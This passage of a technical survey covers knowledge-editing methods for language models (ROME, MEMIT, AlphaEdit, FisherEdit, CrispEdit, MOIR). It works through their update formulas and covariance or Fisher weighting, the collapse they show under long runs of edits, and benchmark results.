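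2. Find the new value. Use gradient descent to search for an output vector that makes the model predict the new answer when it replaces the layer's own output at that token. A second term penalizes the KL divergence from the original model on prompts such as "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.
3. Estimate C, once per model. Meng and colleagues collected 100,000 keys from Wikipedia articles, using every token in the text and not only the names of subjects.
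4. Apply the formula above, with r equal to the new value minus the current output.

In GPT-2 XL a key has 6,400 entries, so inverting C requires at least 6,400 independent keys. The sample of 100,000 is large enough for that.

The derivation assumes that training left W at the least-squares minimum for its stored facts, which nobody can check. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) derives the same formula without this assumption by penalizing ‖ΔK‖², the squared change from the layer's current outputs, whatever those outputs are.

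For the main test, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to which a model would not already give a high probability. They made one edit at a time and checked whether the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, both for the original prompt and for rewordings of it. For related subjects, whose facts should not change, they checked whether the true answer remained more probable than the new one. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 edits.

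| Method | Original prompt | Reworded prompt | Related facts intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND, a network trained to make edits | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. One edit inserted the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Models edited with two of the competing methods then also described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical scientist, but the ROME model did not. Fifteen volunteers judged ROME's text more consistent with the inserted fact than text from capped fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

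An edit also works in only one direction. Changing the Space Needle's location in the model does not change which landmark the model names for Seattle, because a prompt about Seattle has a different subject and therefore a different key.

Capped fine-tuning is the closest method here to an unweighted penalty. It also differs from ROME in many other ways, including which layer it edits and how it finds the change, so the table can't show how much of ROME's advantage comes from C.

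### Writing many facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. Let the columns of K₁ be the new keys and those of R the wanted changes in output. MEMIT doesn't require every edit to succeed exactly. It minimizes the sum of two squared errors,

‖ΔK₀‖² + ‖ΔK₁ − R‖²,

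where K₀ holds the old keys. The first term is the disturbance to old outputs, and the second is the part of the new facts that the change fails to write. Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = RK₁ᵀ, so

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

Here λC stands in for K₀K₀ᵀ, which nobody can observe, and C is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of Wikipedia keys. Since K₀K₀ᵀ is a sum over all the old keys, λ acts as the number of old keys to weigh against each new one. A typical value is 15,000. Raising λ preserved more of the original model but made the edits less successful. The combined score peaked at a λ of around 10,000.

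With a soft penalty, the layer writes only part of each wanted change. For a single fact, Liu, Gao and Wu (2026), in *MetaKE*, show that the part written is

ρ / (1 + ρ), with ρ = kᵀ(λC)⁻¹k.

In the two-input example, lowering λ from 1 to 0.01 raises this part from 50% to 99%. The value of ρ also differs between facts. Across 500 edits, its 95th percentile was 4 to 5 times its 5th percentile on CounterFact and 49 times on a question-answering dataset, so one λ can be too strict for some facts and too lenient for others.

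A rough estimate suggests that the shortfall matters in practice. The average of kᵀC⁻¹k over the keys used to compute C always equals the layer's number of inputs, which is 16,384 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. With λ = 15,000, a typical key therefore has ρ ≈ 1.1, and one layer writes only about 52% of the change, though the keys for the names of edited subjects may not be typical.

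MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers (six in GPT-J). At the first layer, it tries to write a sixth of the change. It then runs the model again, measures what is still missing, and targets a fifth of that at the second layer, and so on until it targets all of the remainder at the last layer. Measuring again lets later edits make up for part of what earlier ones missed. It is also necessary because changing one layer alters the keys of every later one.

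The table shows the results of 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J.

| Method | Original prompt | Reworded prompt | Related facts intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| ROME, one fact after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

ROME worked well for up to 10 facts and began to degrade at 32. After 10,000 facts, all three of its scores were near 50%, about what random guessing between the two answers would give. Fine-tuning inserted the facts but made the model's text highly repetitive. In a more practical test, Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to teach GPT-J which constellation each of 289 stars belongs to, and the model's accuracy rose from 53% to 86%.

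MEMIT is still commonly used. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent all methods that first locate a fact and then edit it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to language models that fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right.

### How the hard and soft versions are related

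ROME and MEMIT look like different algorithms, but Gupta and colleagues show that they share one objective, which is to preserve the outputs for old keys while memorizing new ones. ROME makes memorizing an exact constraint and MEMIT makes it a squared error. The missing combination was an exact constraint for many facts, and they supplied it with a method called EMMET:

Δ = R(K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀC⁻¹.

With one fact this is ROME's formula. We can rewrite MEMIT's formula to match:

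RK₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹ = R(λI + K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀC⁻¹.

This holds because (λI + K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁)K₁ᵀ and K₁ᵀC⁻¹(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ) both equal λK₁ᵀ + K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁K₁ᵀ. MEMIT therefore becomes EMMET as λ approaches zero.

EMMET and MEMIT are even closer in practice. When several keys in a batch are nearly alike, inverting K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁ magnifies rounding errors, so Gupta and colleagues add 0.1 times the identity matrix before inverting. By the identity above, this gives exactly MEMIT's formula with λ = 0.1, which makes the constraint soft again. As one would expect, EMMET performed much like MEMIT in batches of up to 10,000 facts.

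Gupta and colleagues also compared ROME and MEMIT on equal terms, with both editing a single layer, one fact at a time. On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, their combined scores differed by less than 0.1 points. On Llama-2 (7 billion weights), ROME did better on reworded prompts (96.7% against 91.7%), while MEMIT left more related facts intact (82.8% against 80.8%), as expected if MEMIT, the soft version, writes less of each change. For large batches, spreading the edits over several layers helped on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J but not on Llama-2.

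### Collapse under long runs of edits

Facts change over time, so a practical editing method has to work repeatedly on the same model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that, over long runs of ROME and MEMIT edits, models first lose earlier edits and general abilities slowly, then collapse abruptly. Kwon and colleagues review similar findings. In one case, a single editing pass that changed less than 1% of LLaMA-1's weights brought accuracy on unrelated tasks close to zero, and in others, repeated MEMIT edits reduced success on mathematical problems to zero.

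The usual tests had missed this damage because they checked other facts of the same kind as the edited ones, and accuracy on those facts is weak evidence of ability in arithmetic or programming. Some of ROME's problems also had a simpler fix. Gupta and colleagues used r-ROME, a revised version they describe as stable enough to avoid collapse.

Repeated editing also damages more recent models. Kwon and colleagues ran MEMIT repeatedly on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using the standard C from Wikipedia text. On Llama-3.1, MEMIT lost the ability to insert new facts within about 200 edits. All three models' scores for general abilities fell to zero within 100 to 1,000 edits. This score is a harmonic mean of six benchmarks, so a zero on any one of them makes it zero. Mathematics and programming failed first, partly because of the choice of preservation text.

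The formula itself allows damage to accumulate. Each edit starts from the current weights, so the penalty measures only the change since the previous edit, not the total change since the original model. Unlike in elastic weight consolidation, nothing pulls the weights back toward their original values. If each edit disturbs an old output by 0.1r, as in the example, then 100 edits in unrelated directions together disturb it by about r, and 100 edits in the same direction disturb it by 10r.

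The other problem is that C contains only the sampled keys and not those of facts edited earlier. An edit with key k₂ and change r₂ alters the output for an earlier key k₁ by

r₂ (k₂ᵀC⁻¹k₁) / (k₂ᵀC⁻¹k₂),

which can partly undo the earlier edit. A batch avoids this because the formula balances all the new facts against one another. That probably explains much of MEMIT's lead over ROME at 10,000 edits.

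### Why the output factor cancels

These editors weight a change only by the layer's inputs. The previous section showed, for one fact, that adding K-FAC's output factor G makes no difference when an edit must succeed exactly. Kwon and colleagues prove this for any number of facts.

The problem is to minimize tr(ΔᵀGΔC) subject to ΔK₁ = R. The claim is that EMMET's formula, here called Δ*, solves it whatever G is. Any other change that meets the demand can be written as Δ* + E, where EK₁ = 0. Its penalty is

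tr(Δ*ᵀGΔ*C) + tr(EᵀGEC) + 2 tr(EᵀGΔ*C).

Multiplying Δ* by C cancels the C⁻¹ and leaves Δ*C = R(K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀ. Substituting this into the last term and moving K₁ᵀ to the front, which a trace allows, produces the factor K₁ᵀEᵀ. This is the transpose of EK₁, which is zero, so the last term is zero. The middle term can't be negative, because G and C are both positive semidefinite. So no alternative has a lower penalty than Δ*, whose formula does not contain G.

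Kwon and colleagues also call the solution unique, but that further requires G to give every output direction nonzero importance. Without this condition, other changes can have an equally low penalty.

The proof takes the desired changes R as given, but output importance can still matter earlier, when the editor chooses among the many values that would produce the new answer. In ROME, the KL term on the subject's description favors values that change other predictions less.

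Nor does the proof cover the soft version except as λ approaches zero. Take one fact, a squared error on the wanted change, and a K-FAC penalty in which output i has importance gᵢ. The layer then writes a fraction

ρ / (gᵢ + ρ)

of the wanted change in that output, with ρ defined as before. With ρ = 1, an output of importance 0.1 receives 91% of its change and one of importance 10 receives 9%. MEMIT gives every output the same fraction because its designers left G out, and at its usual λ the method is probably far from the limit where G would cancel anyway.

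For exact edits, then, the only importance weights that count are those in C, and everything depends on whether C describes the right inputs.

### The covariance trap

In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) argue that C does harm and that the identity matrix would be better. They studied edits that change several facts about one subject, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters. The key depends on the subject's name, so these facts have nearly the same key and need a single value that encodes all of them, which an existing method, MEMIT-Merge, finds. Models edited this way repeat the new facts when prompted with the original sentence but often fail when a user asks a question or gives an instruction.

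Liu and colleagues explain the failure with two measurements on 200 cases with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The tolerance is the largest random disturbance to the new value at which the model still gives the right answer more than 90% of the time. It averaged 92.9 for a single fact and 23.3 for several facts about one subject. If a new wording moves the key by δ, the edit's effect on the output changes by Δδ, and the deviation is the length of that change. It averaged 26.1 with C and 17.4 with the identity, so replacing C brought the average deviation below the average tolerance for several facts.

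Their explanation is that C⁻¹ has very large entries for directions that ordinary text rarely uses, so it magnifies small differences in wording along them. They add that C is unnecessary for protecting other subjects. Keys of different subjects had an average cosine similarity of 0.04, so they are almost perpendicular, whereas keys for different wordings of the same fact had similarities of 0.88 to 0.92. As in the simplest associative memory, an edit along k therefore hardly affects other subjects' keys.

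The two-input example shows when the first argument holds. A wording that moves the key by (0, 0.2), along the rarely used input, changes the output by 0.20r with C and 0.10r with the identity. A wording that moves it by (0.2, 0), along the common input, changes the output by 0.002r with C and still by 0.10r with the identity. If differences were equally likely in every direction, the identity would always do at least as well on average, because it gives the shortest change that meets the demand. In the example, the typical deviation would be 1.4 times as large with C as with the identity. If wording differences followed the pattern of the sampled text, C would do better.

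Only measurement can settle which case applies, and the measured averages favor the identity. The mathematical derivation adds little support. It drops one term by assuming that K₁ᵀC⁻¹δ is close to zero, then concludes that the deviation is large. But MEMIT's formula, rewritten as above, multiplies δ by K₁ᵀC⁻¹, so the same assumption would make the deviation close to zero.

The comparison of 26.1 with 17.4 is also confounded. In a soft formula, replacing C with the identity changes the penalty's strength as well as its shape, which changes how much of the edit the layer writes. A smaller deviation could therefore partly reflect a weaker edit. A fairer test would scale the identity so that the layer writes the same share of the edit in both versions.

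The second argument fails in the example, where the old key (10, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the edited key and is seven times as long. Real subject keys are much closer to perpendicular. But C is computed from every token of ordinary text, while Liu and colleagues measured similarities only for the keys of subject names. Keys for punctuation, numbers or program code could overlap more with an edited key, and abilities such as arithmetic may depend on those keys.

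Small overlaps also add up over many edits. With the identity matrix, an edit changes the output for another key of equal length by r times their cosine similarity, or 0.04r on average here. One such change is harmless, but after 625 edits whose effects point in unrelated directions, the total change is about as large as one edit.

Liu and colleagues built a full method, RoSE, which uses the identity and also fits the shared value to many wordings of each fact. The table shows its results when they phrased their requests for the edited facts as instructions.

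| Model and method | Edited fact | Reworded | Other facts intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unedited | 26.0% | 38.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT-Merge | 75.5% | 52.8% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RoSE | 86.7% | 63.8% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unedited | 22.4% | 41.2% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT-Merge | 75.1% | 58.5% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RoSE | 87.3% | 66.9% | 64.8% |

RoSE raised success on the edited facts by 11 to 12 points and lost about half a point on other facts. Removing either of its two parts made the results worse, so the identity accounts for some of the gain.

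This is good evidence against C when several facts about one subject are edited at once. It is weaker evidence for single facts, where the tolerance of 92.9 allows a deviation several times larger than 26.1 minus the tolerance of the shared value. We can learn almost nothing from it about long runs of edits, because RoSE has to change all the facts about a subject together and, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, is unsuitable for facts that arrive one after another.

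The penalty can also account for wording while keeping C. Let S be the average of δδᵀ over different wordings of the edited prompts. Replacing C with C + μS penalizes sensitivity to wording as well as disturbance to old keys, and μ sets the balance between them. In the two-input example, these aims conflict because less movement along one input forces more along the other. A real layer has thousands of inputs and may have directions that satisfy both.

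## Null-space projection and Fisher weights in repeated editing (from 2024)

Small disturbances add up over a long run of MEMIT edits, so from 2024 researchers tried stricter protection. One approach, null-space projection, forbids changes along the input directions that ordinary text uses most. Another keeps a soft penalty but gives each weight its own importance, as elastic weight consolidation does. Published results from the two approaches seem to conflict on how much the projection restricts an edit and how much the preservation text matters.

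### Blocking the directions that old text uses

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, brought the null-space projection of Adam-NSCL from continual learning to fact editing. AlphaEdit edits the same kind of layer as MEMIT and uses a similar sample of Wikipedia keys. It has three steps:

1. Compute the second moment C of the sampled keys and find its eigenvectors. These are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each measures how strongly the keys use it.
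2. Discard every direction whose eigenvalue is above 0.01. If the columns of U are the remaining directions, the projector is P = UUᵀ. Multiplying a key by P removes its components along the discarded directions.
3. Find the change that writes the new facts using only what is left of their keys.

For the third step, let K₁ hold the new keys, R the wanted changes in output, and Kₚ the keys of facts from earlier edits. AlphaEdit minimizes

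‖ΔPK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²,

with λ = 1 in the original version. The first term writes the new facts, the second protects earlier edits, and the third is a uniform penalty. The change added to the weights is

RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + λI)⁻¹.

AlphaEdit's update formula is MEMIT's with projected keys, an extra term for earlier edits, and the identity in place of C. It therefore combines a hard constraint on the most used directions with a uniform penalty on the others.

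In the earlier two-input example, C = diag(100, 1) and the edited key is (1, 1). With λ = 1, a threshold of 10 discards the first input and gives a weight change of r(0, 0.5). This produces half of the wanted change in output for the edited key and leaves the output for an old key of (10, 0) unchanged. A threshold of 200 discards neither input, and the weight change becomes r(0.33, 0.33). This produces two thirds of the wanted change but also changes the old key's output by 3.3r.

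Fang and colleagues prove that if the discarded directions include every one with a nonzero eigenvalue, the layer's outputs for the sampled keys cannot change. But such a projector would leave almost nothing to edit. ROME's formula needs the inverse of C, which exists only if every direction has some importance, and in that case the exact null space is empty. This is why AlphaEdit needs a threshold, and with one the guarantee becomes approximate. If C is an average over old keys k and τ is the threshold, any change Δ confined to the remaining directions satisfies

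average of ‖Δk‖² = tr(ΔCΔᵀ) ≤ τ‖Δ‖².

The damage to old outputs therefore depends on the size of the change as well as the threshold, and the uniform penalty limits that size.

Fang and colleagues applied 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3 (8 billion weights) in batches, starting each batch from the weights the previous one produced.

| Method | Original prompt | Reworded prompt | Related facts intact |
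|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3% | 67.8% | 46.6% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit did far better than MEMIT in every column of the table, and Fang and colleagues report an average gain of 36.7% from adding the projection to existing editors. The share of related facts left intact still fell by almost 22 points, so in practice the protection is far from complete. We also can't tell from the table what caused the improvement, because AlphaEdit both adds a projector and replaces MEMIT's weighted penalty with a uniform one.

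### Longer runs, newer models and other languages

Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reran the released code in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. On Llama-3 they obtained 99.3%, 93.4% and 69.0% for the three columns above, and their results on two older models were also close to the originals. They could not reproduce two measures of the quality of generated text. For example, their score for consistency with the edited fact was 3.4, compared with 32.4 in the original paper. But their score before editing was about the same as after, so the two groups probably computed it differently.

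Suresh and Hariharan then extended the runs to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, the most tested in the original paper, and degraded after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also lowered scores on general benchmarks and weakened the models' refusal behavior. On newer model families the advantage was uneven. On Llama-3.2 with 1 billion weights, for example, the edits succeeded on 91.7% of original prompts, but the share of related facts left intact fell from 85.1% to 60.0%. They attribute the unevenness to the method's assumptions about how a model is built. Phi-3, for instance, merges weight matrices that the code treats as separate.

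An edit should also change the same fact in other languages, but often it doesn't. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) edited Llama-3.1 (8 billion weights) in English and tested it in five languages. With AlphaEdit on CounterFact, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 97.0% of cases in English and 89.6% in German, but only 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu.

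Their explanation uses a ratio from the previous section. Let k₁ be the English key, k₂ the key for the same fact in another language, and r₁ the change written for k₁. With ROME, the output for k₂ changes by αr₁, where

α = k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁).

α measures how much one edit disturbs another. It should be small for unrelated facts and close to 1 for a fact and its translation. In the experiments, it peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu.

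A larger α would not be enough, though. If the second language needs a change r₂, the remaining error is r₂ − αr₁, and no value of α can remove the part of r₂ that is perpendicular to r₁. Verma and colleagues found that this part was large in both models they studied and identified it as the main obstacle. Training a model to give translations similar internal representations raised α, but it only partly improved the transfer of edits and somewhat reduced general performance. A different importance matrix has the same limitation, because in ROME's formula it can only change α.

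### Removing the projector

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, examined AlphaEdit's two components separately, starting with the projector P. In a Llama-3 layer with thousands of inputs, only a few dozen directions exceeded the default threshold, so P was almost identical to the identity matrix. The same was true on the other models they edited.

They then switched the projector off without changing anything else. For most values of λ they tried, this barely changed the scores on original prompts, reworded prompts and related facts. Changing λ had a much larger effect. At λ = 0.00001, the changes grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and the model collapsed. At 0.0001, their size spiked occasionally, and from 0.001 upward it stayed bounded. These results fit the inequality above, because when almost every direction is open, the size of the change is the main thing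 left to control.

The uniform penalty hardly needs tuning once it is strong enough to prevent runaway growth. Between λ = 0.001 and λ = 1, AlphaEdit's average over the three scores varied by only 0.8 points on Llama-3, 1.6 on Qwen2.5 and 0.4 on Olmo-3.

Yang and colleagues also tried a stricter projector with a lower threshold. It kept more related facts intact, but success on both kinds of prompt dropped sharply. The directions used for old text partly overlap with those needed for an edit.

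### An importance for every weight

Yang and colleagues concluded that the penalty should act on individual weights instead of whole directions. Their method, FisherEdit, removes the projector and minimizes

‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔKₚ‖² + λ Σᵢⱼ FᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ²,

where Fᵢⱼ is the diagonal empirical Fisher for the weight from input j to output i. They estimate it once, from 1,000 multiple-choice questions in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions on many subjects.

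No weight appears in more than one row of Δ, so the problem splits into a separate one for each output. Let δᵢ and rᵢ be the i-th rows of Δ and R, and let Dᵢ be the diagonal matrix built from row i of F. Setting the derivative to zero gives

δᵢ = rᵢK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ + λDᵢ)⁻¹.

Inverting a matrix as wide as the layer for every output would take too long. But K₁K₁ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ has only as many independent directions as there are edited facts, so a standard identity allows each inverse to be computed by solving a system of that size. Each new fact enlarges the system, so this saves less time as edits accumulate.

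Unlike C, the matrix Dᵢ can differ from one output to the next. Suppose the key is again (1, 1), with λ = 0.01, no earlier edits and a desired change of 1 in each of two outputs. If the first output has importances (100, 1) and the second (1, 100), the two rows of the update are about (0.01, 0.98) and (0.98, 0.01). Each row changes its more important weight much less than the other. With C, the two rows would have to be proportional to each other.

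This also explains why the proof that the output factor cancels doesn't apply to FisherEdit. The proof assumes that the importance of a weight is an output factor times an input factor. A table with a separate importance for each weight generally can't be factored this way, so differences between outputs still matter even when an edit must succeed exactly.

The main test applied about 1,000 CounterFact edits (975 after removing incomplete records) to Llama-3 in batches of 100. The table also includes AlphaEdit at the same λ of 0.001, from a separate comparison by Yang and colleagues. The average is over the three scores.

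| Penalty | Original prompt | Reworded prompt | Related facts intact | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no projector | 99.90 | 91.02 | 72.22 | 87.71 |
| Uniform, with projector (AlphaEdit) | 99.90 | 90.77 | 74.95 | 88.54 |
| Fisher, no projector | 99.90 | 90.92 | 75.68 | 88.83 |
| Fisher, highest 1% set to the median | 99.49 | 90.87 | 74.03 | 88.13 |
| Fisher, all but the highest 10% set to the median | 99.69 | 91.49 | 74.29 | 88.49 |

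Fisher weights left 3.5 points more related facts intact than uniform weights, without reducing edit success. Flattening the highest 1% of the importances removed about half of that advantage. Random importances did worse than uniform ones on all three measures, so not every uneven penalty helps.

The second row is harder to reconcile with the claim that the projector does little. The first two rows reportedly differ only in the projector, yet it raised the share of related facts left intact by 2.7 points, which is most of the gain from the Fisher weights. Yang and colleagues found the overlap across most of the range of λ, but 0.001 is close to the value where editing becomes unstable, so the projector may matter more at that setting. An unreported difference between the two programs could also explain the gain.

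The size of the Fisher advantage is uncertain too. In the uniform run, Yang and colleagues set every importance to 1 and kept λ at 0.001. They do not mention rescaling the Fisher values, so the two penalties may have differed in overall strength as well as in relative importances. AlphaEdit with its best λ is a fairer comparison, and FisherEdit's average was higher than AlphaEdit's by 0.3 points on Llama-3, 1.9 on Qwen2.5 and 1.0 on Olmo-3.

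FisherEdit's advantage over AlphaEdit also shifted to a different measure when they repeated the comparison on Llama-3 with three random orders of the edits. The two methods left nearly the same share of related facts intact (73.9% for FisherEdit and 73.8% for AlphaEdit), but FisherEdit succeeded on 92.7% of reworded prompts and AlphaEdit on 90.2%. They did not repeat the comparison with the uniform penalty, so the 3.5-point gap there comes from single runs.

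The gains over AlphaEdit were largest in the models where importance was most concentrated. In the first edited layer, the top 1% of weights held 17% of the total importance in Llama-3, 30% in Olmo-3 and 53% in Qwen2.5, and the gains increased in the same order. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but one would expect it, because a weighted penalty is the same as a uniform one when all weights are equally important.

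FisherEdit also did less damage to general abilities than AlphaEdit. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after all of them. AlphaEdit's perplexity rose more, and its performance on programming and graduate-level science questions dropped noticeably. Preparation took 18 minutes for FisherEdit, compared with almost 11 hours for AlphaEdit's matrix.

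Importances estimated before editing could go out of date, so Yang and colleagues measured them again after editing, on the same questions. The ranking of the weights had changed little (correlations of 0.86 to 0.90), and 72% to 75% of the weights in the top tenth stayed there. Updating the importances after every batch lowered the average by about half a point. But the updates used the newly edited facts, not the original questions, so this shows only that adding the edits to the preservation data didn't help.

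### Curvature in place of inputs

Ikram and colleagues kept the projection but changed what it protects. As described earlier, their method CrispEdit measures damage with a Bregman divergence. For one example with loss ℓ, old network output f₀ and new output f, it is

ℓ(f) − ℓ(f₀) − ∇ℓ(f₀)ᵀ(f − f₀).

Suppose the loss is (f − 3)², where f is the model's output, and the old output is 1, so the model is not at the minimum. Moving the output to 2 lowers the loss from 4 to 1, while moving it to 0 raises the loss to 9. The divergence is 1 in both cases, because here it depends only on the distance from the old output.

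For a small weight change Δ, the divergence is about ½ΔᵀBΔ, where B is the Gauss–Newton matrix, the average of JᵀHJ over the preservation data. J contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights, and H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs.

This form gives a short proof of the earlier result that blocking inputs is the stricter rule. If Δa = 0 for every old input a, then JΔ = 0 for every example, so ΔᵀBΔ = 0. The exact null space of the inputs therefore lies inside the null space of the curvature.

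B is too large to store, so CrispEdit approximates it for each layer using K-FAC's input factor A and output factor G. Each eigenvector of A paired with one of G gives a direction in weight space, and the curvature in that direction is the product of their eigenvalues. At each training step, CrispEdit expresses the gradient in these directions, sets the entries with high curvature to zero, and converts the result back to the original coordinates.

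Suppose A has eigenvalues 100 and 1, and G has eigenvalues 1 and 0.001. The four products are 100, 1, 0.1 and 0.001. A cutoff of 0.5 blocks the directions with products 100 and 1 and allows the other two. An input-only projector that blocks the input direction with eigenvalue 100 would also block the direction with product 100, but it would block the fairly safe direction with product 0.1 and allow the more harmful one with product 1.

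Ikram and colleagues first compared the projections on a small network trained on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing. They varied the threshold for each method, which makes this their cleanest comparison. Projection based on curvature gave a good trade-off between the two tasks, and the K-FAC version came fairly close to the exact one. Projection based only on inputs did worse.

They then made 3,000 edits to Llama-3, using question-and-answer facts from the ZsRE dataset. The model wrote out its answers, and another language model judged them. GSM8K is a benchmark of school mathematics problems.

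| Method | Edited facts, with a question-and-answer prompt | Edited facts, question alone | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.1% | 2.9% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.8% | 9.9% | 69.3% | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning one selected layer | 69.5% | 25.2% | 69.5% | 75.5% |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6% | 1.9% | 69.2% | 39.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 52.7% | 45.5% |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 69.5% | 76.0% |

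CrispEdit did best on the edited facts without measurable harm to the benchmarks. Each benchmark score comes from 200 questions, so differences of two or three points mean little. After 10,000 edits, CrispEdit still answered 77.4% of the edited questions and 71.0% of GSM8K correctly, while AlphaEdit scored 0.3% and 0%.

Fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer preserved general abilities as well as CrispEdit did, without importance weights. CrispEdit did better on the edits themselves, especially when the question came without a prompt. On two other datasets, AlphaEdit beat CrispEdit on questions without a prompt, by 73.9% to 28.4% in one case.

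CrispEdit preserves mathematics and instruction following much better than AlphaEdit, but its edits may spread further to related facts. In a separate CounterFact test that supplied the correct answer token by token, AlphaEdit scored 69.1% on related facts and CrispEdit scored 55.2%.

CrispEdit needed relatively little preservation data. With 100 Wikipedia samples, it kept GSM8K accuracy at 75.0%, compared with 57.5% with 10 samples and 50.0% without projection. Edit success depended more on the threshold, which sets the share of the curvature that is blocked. On ZsRE, raising this share from 70% to 99% reduced edit success from 80.5% to 37.8%. On CounterFact, lowering it to 50% reduced GSM8K accuracy to 43.5%, so a threshold that suits one set of edits can work badly for another.

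### Choosing the text to preserve

AlphaEdit and MEMIT usually estimate C from Wikipedia, which contains little mathematics or code. Kwon and colleagues suspected that this is why mathematical and coding abilities fail first under repeated editing. Their method, MOIR, instead estimates C from text the model generates.

When a chat model generated texts from its usual beginning-of-text marker, more than 52% began with the marker for an assistant's turn, and most were typical chatbot answers. MOIR therefore starts each text with one random token from the vocabulary and lets the model continue. The results include program code, quizzes, prose and several languages. Four random tokens worked less well than one, probably because the model can rarely continue them sensibly. Generating 100,000 texts takes about two hours per model.

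One of the models, OLMo-2, has public training data, which allowed a comparison with the original mixture. The table shows OLMo-2's scores after 2,000 MEMIT edits made in one batch. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

| Source of C | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 77.3% | 39.0% |
| Wikipedia, usual copy | 35.2% | 14.0% |
| Wikipedia, from the Dolma text collection | 37.8% | 23.2% |
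| Original training mixture | 48.5% | 23.8% |
| Text written by the model | 48.3% | 26.8% |

The model's own text did about as well as the training mixture, so developers without access to the original data lose little by using it. Every source only delayed the damage, and none kept the GSM8K score above about 5% after 5,000 edits. The programming result is puzzling because a different copy of Wikipedia helped almost as much as the full mixture, although it should contain no more code than the usual copy. A lack of code in the preservation text therefore can't be the whole explanation.

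Part of the gain on OLMo-2 could also come from weaker edits, which disturb the model less. The edited model predicted 82.9% of the tokens in the new answers correctly with Wikipedia text and 76.7% with the model's own text. On Llama-3.1, however, this share was slightly higher with the model's own text (93.0% against 91.6%), and GSM8K accuracy after 2,000 edits was still 37.5%, compared with 4.0% with Wikipedia text.

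With AlphaEdit, the differences were largest on Qwen3-8B, which solves 88.2% of GSM8K before editing. After 20,000 edits in a batch, it solved 79.9% with its own text and 10.9% with Wikipedia. With edits made one at a time, its GSM8K score fell to 0.2% with Wikipedia within 5,000 edits, compared with 56.6% with its own text.

### Is the projection too strict or too loose?

Ikram and colleagues call AlphaEdit's projection too restrictive, while Yang and colleagues find that it restricts almost nothing. Both can be right, because Ikram and colleagues' proof concerns the exact null space, while Yang and colleagues measured the projection at its default threshold. Ikram and colleagues note that AlphaEdit needs a threshold so permissive that its null space becomes a loose approximation. Yang and colleagues' stricter projector confirms why, since it protected more but edited worse. These experiments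 found no threshold at which an input-only projection was both strict and useful for editing.

Adam-NSCL's projection, at the setting used there, was too loose in the directions that mattered. When the test supplied the correct answer token by token, Adam-NSCL reproduced 98.8% of the ZsRE edits, but it lost more of GSM8K than fine-tuning without any projection. A projection that is too strict should instead protect old abilities and fail to write the new facts. The tests on large language models also don't isolate the benefit of K-FAC's output factor, because CrispEdit edits later layers than AlphaEdit usually does and uses gradient descent instead of a formula.

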